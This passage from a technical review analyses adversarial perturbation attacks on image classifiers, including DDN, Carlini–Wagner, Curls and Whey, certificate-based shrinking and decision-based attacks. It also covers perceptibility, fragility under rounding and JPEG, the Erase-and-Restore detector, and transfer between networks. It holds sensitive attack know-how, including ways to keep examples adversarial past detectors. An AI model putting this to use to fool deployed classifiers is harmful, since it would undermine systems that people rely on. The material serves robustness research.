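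The short Carlini–Wagner run ended with a median l2 norm three times as large as DDN's after 100 steps. A trimming method tested only on that run could halve the median and still leave it 1.5 times as large as DDN's, so a large reduction from a weak starting attack is poor evidence for trimming.

DDN had the lower mean, but DeepFool had the smaller median. Part of the difference may come from rounding, which Rony and colleagues describe only for DDN. After rounding, any changed value differs by at least one grey level, so a perturbation with a norm of 0.319 can alter at most about 6,600 of the image's 268,203 values, or 2.5%. DDN's typical ImageNet perturbation is therefore already concentrated on a small share of the values, without any sensitivity map or removal step.

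### How much is left to trim?

Ten times as many steps lowered DDN's median norm by only about 1% on each of the three datasets. The perturbations may still not have been minimal, because a search can settle in a poor direction. Rony and colleagues also kept the smallest perturbation that DDN, DeepFool or the full Carlini–Wagner search found for each image. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, this lowered the median from DDN's 0.137 to 0.122, or 11%. DDN must therefore have left at least that much excess on some images. Trimming may not be able to remove it, because the other attacks could have found entirely different directions.

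Shi and colleagues test trimming more directly in their white-box experiments, where the attacker uses the attacked network's own gradients. I-FGSM, which repeats small gradient steps, had about as many queries as their own attack. The table gives median l2 distances on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Network | I-FGSM | Curls | Curls and Whey |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.0800 | 0.0731 | 0.0627 |
| Inception v3 | 0.1132 | 0.1243 | 0.1252 |
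| Inception-ResNet v2 | 0.1293 | 0.1501 | 0.1485 |
| NASNet | 0.1173 | 0.1360 | 0.1354 |

Whey lowered the median by 14% on ResNet-18 and changed it by about 1% or less on the other three networks. I-FGSM, which does no trimming, beat the combined attack on those three and also had the smaller median on three of four ImageNet networks. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the random noise their attack adds when it computes gradients, which helps an example transfer to another network but hurts when the gradients are already exact.

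On Inception v3, the means differ far more than the medians. The mean is 0.1518 for I-FGSM, 0.2194 for Curls alone and 0.9200 for the combined attack. Whey keeps a change only if it shrinks the perturbation, so its steps can't have raised the mean. But the combined attack uses 80 of its 200 queries for Whey, which leaves fewer for gradient steps, and it may have ended far from the original on a few images as a result. If 50 of the 2,000 images ended at a distance of about 28, they would account for the whole difference from Curls alone.

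### Optimising under a limit or clipping afterwards

The clipping test by Shirian and colleagues compared similar options under the l1 norm, with a total budget of 4. It used APGD-L1, which raises the loss within a budget, and FMN-L1, which looks for the smallest norm. Both attacks succeeded on about 92% of images when they obeyed the limit of 16/255 per value throughout. With clipping only afterwards, APGD-L1 succeeded on 47% and FMN-L1 on 4%.

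In uncapped APGD-L1 runs at matched l1 norms, the 31 largest of the 3,072 changes typically held 73% of the total. If the attack uses its full budget of 4, those 31 changes add up to about 2.9, and clipping them to the limit leaves at most 1.95. By this rough calculation, clipping removes at least about a quarter of the total change without replacing it. An attack that obeys the limit from the start can use that quarter on other pixels.

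An attack that shrinks the l2 norm also has to make up for the effect it loses. Norm-preserving rescaling does so by strengthening the remaining blocks, and DDN does so with the next gradient step.

The size of the gap doesn't carry over to regional removal, because clipping weakens the largest changes, which in a good l1 attack are often among the most useful, while regional removal aims to cut perturbation that has little effect. The experiment also didn't reuse the budget that clipping freed. A fairer test of shrinking would scale up the unclipped changes or continue the attack from the clipped image. The experiment measured success within fixed limits, so it doesn't show which version would reach the smaller l2 norm.

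Restricting an attack from the start can help it if its search is weak. On 700 ImageNet images, a limit of 64/255 raised APGD-L1's success rate from 88.7% to 92.7%. Every perturbation allowed under the limit is also allowed without it, so the unrestricted search must have missed some that would have succeeded. When Shirian and colleagues kept the best of five runs, the advantage shrank from 4 percentage points to 2. The benefit of a regional mask could also shrink as the search improves, so a test of masking should include a run with more search effort and no mask.

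### Shrinking with a certificate

Some classifiers come with a certificate, a radius around an image within which the label provably can't change. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, use these certificates to shrink perturbations without a sensitivity map. They mainly attack classifiers protected by randomised smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the certified l2 radius is

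r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the most common label's share, p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Sampling makes the guarantee hold with high probability rather than with certainty.

A certificate protects whatever label the classifier gives, including a wrong one. Around an adversarial example with certified radius r, every image within that radius has the same wrong label. The attacker can therefore move almost that far towards the original image without any risk of restoring the correct label. They then compute a new certificate and repeat. (The printed update formula has the opposite sign, which would move the image away from the original.)

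Suppose σ is 0.5, the wrong label's share is 90% and the runner-up's is 10%. The certified radius is then 0.64. If the perturbation has a norm of 2, the attacker can reduce it to just over 1.36 in one step. As the example gets closer to the decision boundary, the shares become more equal and the safe steps get shorter.

Moving straight towards the original is the best use of a single certificate. By the triangle inequality, a move of length r can reduce the norm by at most r, and the straight move reduces it by exactly r. An attacker could instead use the certificate to remove any set of blocks with a combined norm below 0.64, but that would lower the total norm only from 2 to about 1.89.

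The drawback is that straight moves follow the same line as boundary search, so they don't concentrate the perturbation. The attack can change direction only when the certified radius reaches zero. It then takes a small gradient step to make the wrong label more secure.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the attack reached a median norm of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for PGD, which repeats gradient steps of a fixed length. The success rates were nearly equal, at 91% for the attack and 92% for PGD, and the attack took 0.53 seconds per image while PGD took 2.17. On ImageNet, the attack had a median norm of 1.14 and PGD had 2.05, but the attack succeeded on only 63% of images, compared with 82% for PGD. Since the medians cover only successful attacks, some of the difference between them could come from PGD also succeeding on harder images.

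These results don't isolate the effect of the shrinking step, because Cullen and colleagues also use certificates to choose step lengths before the label changes. They don't report results for PGD followed by an ordinary boundary search, which would be the natural control. The method also requires the certificate, or the label shares and a good estimate of σ to compute it, so it doesn't help an attacker who sees only the final label.

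### Do newer decision-based attacks leave less to remove?

Attackers who see only labels can start from a better direction or search more effectively instead of shrinking the perturbation afterwards. Random directions are a very poor start. On CIFAR-10, a random pattern of plus and minus signs has a cosine similarity of 0.1 or more to a given gradient only about once in 67 million draws, assuming the gradient isn't dominated by a few values.

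Liu and colleagues therefore choose the starting signs from the original image, which takes no queries. They divide the image into small blocks, measure the strength of coarse and fine patterns in each block, and use those measurements to generate a random pattern. They prove that, under their assumptions, the resulting direction is closer to the gradient's signs than a random direction is.

An attack that changes every value by the same amount suits the l-infinity norm but not the l2 norm. In the linear model, if the gradient values follow a bell curve, even a perturbation with every sign right has an l2 norm 25% above the minimum needed for the same effect. Ideal rescaling could therefore cut the norm by 20%, and by more if some signs are wrong. This makes regional shrinking promising for this kind of attack, but only if the attacker accepts larger changes at some pixels.

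Targeted attacks have a different starting problem. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, take a photograph with the desired label, note whether each of its values is above or below the original's, and search along that pattern of signs. They compared this with using photographs from other categories, on 5,000 images per dataset:

| Dataset | Other photograph reaches the desired label | Photograph with the desired label |
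|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 10.1% |

Even with the right photograph, nine out of ten ImageNet directions failed. GuidedRay creates varied versions of the photograph, tests each direction with one query, and refines the first that works. It had the highest success rate among six attacks at 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries. But the difficulty of finding a direction that works is specific to sign patterns. An l2 attacker can start from the photograph itself, which already has the desired label, so these gains are weak evidence about l2 distances.

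*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* moves the attacker's search into the compressed space of an autoencoder, a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from it. The attack alters the original image's list, reconstructs both the altered and the unaltered version, and adds the difference between the two reconstructions to the original image. The subtraction cancels much of the autoencoder's own error, which would otherwise add to the perturbation.

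The paper reports perturbations six times smaller than those of earlier attacks in targeted tests on a ResNet-50. It attributes part of the gain to doubling the available dimensions from k to 2k, where k is the length of the list. That argument is weak because 2k applies to differences between any two reconstructions. In an attack on one image, the unaltered reconstruction is fixed, so the available perturbations have at most k dimensions. The search also minimises the change to the list, which is only indirectly related to the l2 norm in pixels.

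None of these three methods includes a step that removes or rescales perturbation region by region after the search. The experiments with PAR used attacks from 2021 or earlier, so the gain over current attacks remains unmeasured. It could well be smaller than the gain over the Boundary Attack, since PAR made SurFree's median slightly worse in three cases. A direct test would give each newer attack 1,000 queries, then repeat the run with 60 of them reserved for PAR.

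## What does a smaller, more concentrated perturbation lose?

The attacks so far were compared by how small they make the l2 norm, but a small norm can have drawbacks. Concentrating a perturbation can make the remaining changes easier to see. If the perturbation is shrunk until the image is just past the decision boundary, slight damage to the image can restore the correct label, and the example often fails to fool other classifiers.

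### When is a smaller perturbation easier to see?

If k pixel values all change by the same amount and the perturbation's l2 norm is r, each value changes by r/√k. The table lists the change per value for a norm of 1 on a 224 × 224 colour image.

| Values changed | Change to each | In grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 0.0026 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 255 |

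The 100 values could form a spot about six pixels wide and 25 grey levels brighter than its surroundings, which would stand out against a clear sky.

PAR and Whey avoid this problem because they only remove or weaken perturbation. Rescaling can cause it, as can attacks that concentrate a fixed perturbation budget on sensitive pixels.

Shirian and Vadaei measured this drawback for their reward, which raised success rates under an l1 budget. The table compares it with PMA, a similar attack without the reward. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two images window by window and equals 1 if they are identical. LPIPS and DISTS compare images using a neural network's features, and higher values mean the images are less similar.

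| Dataset | Attack | Largest change (grey levels) | LPIPS | DISTS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PMA | 10.8 | 0.0023 | 0.061 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | With the reward | 16.8 | 0.0030 | 0.076 | 0.955 |
| ImageNet | PMA | 11.5 | 0.0416 | 0.082 | 0.950 |
| ImageNet | With the reward | 16.9 | 0.0506 | 0.103 | 0.937 |

The largest change grew by about half, and all three similarity measures got worse, although the total absolute change was slightly smaller. The same happened on CIFAR-100 and when Shirian and Vadaei compared only images on which both attacks had succeeded. They conclude that the reward doesn't improve visual quality.

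The experiment doesn't show that concentration is to blame at a fixed l2 norm. A simplified form of SSIM helps to separate the two effects. If the perturbation in a window averages zero and is unrelated to the image there, then

SSIM = (2σ² + C) / (2σ² + τ² + C),

where σ is the standard deviation of the original pixel values, τ is that of the perturbation, and C is a small constant, usually 0.0009. For small perturbations, the shortfall from 1 grows in proportion to τ², and therefore to the squared l2 norm. If Shirian and Vadaei's measure of spread works like effective support, the reward raised the squared norm by about 45% on ImageNet and doubled it on CIFAR-10. The shortfall in SSIM rose by 26% and 155%. The larger norm could therefore explain the whole loss on ImageNet and most of it on CIFAR-10.

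The formula also shows that SSIM depends heavily on the perturbation's location. A perturbation with τ = 0.03, or about 8 grey levels, gives an SSIM of 0.55 in a smooth window with σ = 0.01 and 0.99 in a textured window with σ = 0.2, although its l2 norm is the same in both.

An attacker can account for this by giving each block a visibility weight v_i = 1/(2σ² + C) and minimising the weighted squared norm. In the linear model, the best scale for a block is then proportional to c_i/(v_i·n_i) instead of c_i/n_i. The smooth window's weight is about 74 times the textured window's, so the attacker should perturb the smooth window only if it is very sensitive.

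In a simpler method, the attacker sorts the blocks of a finished perturbation by visibility and uses binary search to find how many of the most visible ones can lose their perturbation while keeping the wrong label. A 224 × 224 image has 3,136 blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, so this takes only about 12 queries. But the order doesn't depend on what each block contributes to the wrong label, so the search may stop early at a smooth block that the attack needs.

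SSIM isn't a reliable substitute for human judgement either. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) call it limited in *Walking on the Edge* and suggest that measuring imperceptibility may be as hard as classification.

### How little damage restores the correct label?

Every perturbation that ends at the decision boundary is fragile, whether or not it is concentrated.

Rounding an adversarial image to whole grey levels can be enough to restore the correct label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* notes that this rarely matters when pixels change by 10% of their range, but can't be ignored for much smaller changes. If rounding spoils an example, Carlini and Wagner repair it by changing one pixel value at a time.

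A better solution is to round during the attack, so that later steps can compensate for the rounding. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an attack that first crosses the decision boundary and then moves along it to reduce the norm. With 100 gradient computations per image, every version fooled an ImageNet network on all images, but the norms differed greatly.

| When the attack rounds | Mean l2 norm |
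|---|---|
| Only at the end | 1.43 |
| After every step | 0.32 |
| After every step, with step lengths adjusted for rounding | 0.28 |

The final rounding accounts for at most 1.02 of the mean norm of 1.43, because it moves each value in a 299 × 299 colour image by at most half a grey level. The mean norm must therefore have been at least 0.41 before rounding.

*DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down, so that rounding helps the attack, but this increases the l2 norm. If every value needs rounding, ignoring which whole number is nearer doubles the typical error, from a norm of 0.44 to 0.88 on a 224 × 224 colour image. That increase would not be worthwhile for a perturbation that started with a norm of 0.3.

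Compression changes the image more than rounding does. *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports that accuracy on adversarial images recovers as JPEG compression gets stronger, then falls once the compression is too strong. Compression also makes clean images easier to attack. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) examined the regions around 100 correctly classified images and found that stronger compression brought the decision boundary closer. Compression is therefore a poor defence against an attacker who expects it, because they can exploit this by including compression in the attack.

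Zuo and Zeng (2021), in *Exploiting the Sensitivity of L2 Adversarial Examples to Erase-and-Restore*, use the fragility of l2 examples to detect them:

1. Erase a random 10% of the image's pixels.
2. Fill the gaps from the surrounding pixels with inpainting, a technique for repairing damaged pictures.
3. Repeat with new random pixels until there are 11 restored images.
4. Run the classifier on the input and all the restored images, and pass its outputs to a detector trained on clean and adversarial examples.

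In a preliminary test on 1,000 ImageNet images, erasing and restoring 5% of the pixels once left 96.3% of the clean images correctly classified. It cut the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack from 100% to about 4.1%. These are the results for the version of the full detector with the fewest false alarms:

| Dataset and network | Clean images flagged | Carlini–Wagner examples detected | DeepFool examples detected |
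|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.0% | 100% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 0.9% | 99.2–99.4% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.7% | 98.9–99.3% | 95.0% |

The false alarms are a bigger problem than they appear to be in the table. If one ImageNet picture in a thousand were adversarial, the detector would flag about 27 clean pictures for every adversarial one it caught.

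The experiments also tested only examples fairly close to the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner's attack can require a minimum gap between the wrong label's score and the next highest score. Zuo and Zeng tried gaps of 0, 0.4 and 1, and the detector did equally well at all three. But a gap of 1 makes the wrong label only 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up, so the results are weak evidence about examples much further past the boundary.

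Zuo and Zeng also tested an attacker who knows about the detector. For each of 500 CIFAR-10 images, they ran the attack up to 150 times from different random starts and checked every intermediate image against the detector. The attack got past the detector for only 21 of the 500 images (4.2%).

A real attacker might be stronger than this one. The attack relied on finding an image that happened to pass and did not optimise the image to stay adversarial after erasing. Zuo and Zeng also left the required score gap at 0, because they expected a larger gap to make the attacker's task harder. But a larger gap is the obvious way to keep an image adversarial after some damage. *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020) describes many defences that looked strong against static or fairly weak attacks but were soon broken by stronger ones. No independent test of Erase-and-Restore seems to have appeared since, so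 its detection rates are best treated as provisional.

In the linear model, a perturbation can survive the erasure with a norm modestly above the minimum. Suppose k pixels contribute equally to the wrong label and the restored pixels contribute nothing. Erasing a random 10% of the image then removes 10% of the effect on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3/√k. For 10,000 pixels, the loss rarely exceeds 10.6%, and a norm 12% above the minimum compensates for it. For 100 pixels, the loss can reach 16%, and compensating for that takes a norm 19% above the minimum. Concentration therefore makes the example somewhat less stable, but lacking the extra norm matters more.

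The attacker can also use concentration to gain surplus instead of a smaller norm. In the four-block example, the best scales reduced the norm from 2 to 1.569 at the boundary. Scaling the concentrated perturbation back up to a norm of 2 raises its effect to 27% above the threshold, whereas the original perturbation has no surplus at that norm. Comparing two attacks' norms is therefore fair only if both leave the same surplus.

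### Does the perturbation still fool other classifiers?

An attacker who uses a substitute model needs the perturbation to transfer to the target classifier. Shrinking the perturbation until it only just reaches the substitute's decision boundary makes transfer less likely, because the target's boundary may be further away in that direction.

Concentration can help or hurt transfer. Suppose two linear classifiers, A and B, each have a gradient of length 2 and change their label when a perturbation shifts their score by 2. Their gradients share a component of length 1, and the remaining components are perpendicular to each other. The table gives the norm needed to fool each classifier.

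| Direction of the perturbation | Norm needed for A | Norm needed for B |
|---|---|---|
| A's gradient | 1 | 4 |
| Shared component only | 2 | 2 |

The smallest perturbation that fools A has only a quarter of the effect needed to fool B. Concentrating on the shared component doubles the norm needed to fool A but halves the norm needed to fool B. Concentrating on whatever A is sensitive to may therefore reduce transfer, while concentrating on what both classifiers use can improve it.

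In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Centralized Perturbation*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2023) look for such shared features among spatial frequencies, which describe how coarse or fine a pattern is. In their view, restricting a perturbation to parts of the image is not enough to make it transfer. In the regional-mask experiment by Ozbulak and colleagues, about a quarter of the examples that had fooled a second network stopped fooling it after masking.

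At each step of an ordinary gradient attack, Wu and colleagues split the perturbation into brightness and colour and convert each part into frequency coefficients. They keep a third of all coefficients, mostly brightness ones, and set the rest to zero. They use a gradient update to choose the coefficients that most reduce the substitute model's confidence in the correct label. Across five attacks, three substitute models and six target networks, this raised the transfer success rate by an average of what appears to be 11.7 percentage points.

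A control experiment shows where the gain comes from. These are average transfer rates from a ResNet-50 to the six target networks, for two of the attacks, MI-FGSM and SI-NI-FGSM:

| Coefficients kept | MI-FGSM | SI-NI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Random selection, fixed | 31.4% | 34.5% |
| Random selection, new at each step | 31.7% | 28.5% |
| Lowest frequencies | 40.0% | 40.3% |
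| Chosen with the gradient | 41.0% | 42.4% |

Keeping the lowest frequencies provides nearly all the benefit, and choosing coefficients for each image adds only one or two percentage points. These networks therefore seem to share mainly a sensitivity to coarse patterns.

The perturbations were not necessarily smaller in l2 norm, because Wu and colleagues tripled the limit on the change to each pixel value to compensate for the discarded coefficients. If the original perturbation was spread evenly over the coefficients, keeping a third of them at triple strength would make the l2 norm about 1.7 times as large. If the random selections had the same limit, their results suggest that a higher limit isn't enough by itself, at least for MI-FGSM. For SI-NI-FGSM, the fixed random selection gained almost 7 percentage points, so part of the improvement there may not depend on choosing the right frequencies.

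Concentrating the perturbations on coarse patterns also helped them survive filtering. After JPEG compression at quality 75, the average transfer rate was 41.9% with Wu and colleagues' method and 31.0% with ordinary MI-FGSM. After a reduction to 3 bits per colour value, the rates were 38.5% and 28.6%. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that both filters are designed to preserve an image's dominant features, so they also preserve a perturbation concentrated there.

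These results are compatible with the loss of transfer at the boundary because they concern the perturbation's direction, while boundary search changes only its length. Wu and colleagues' attacks run for a fixed number of steps and don't shrink the result afterwards. To measure both effects, researchers could generate perturbations with and without choosing frequencies, scale each finished perturbation to several distances past the substitute's boundary, and count how many other networks it fools at each distance.
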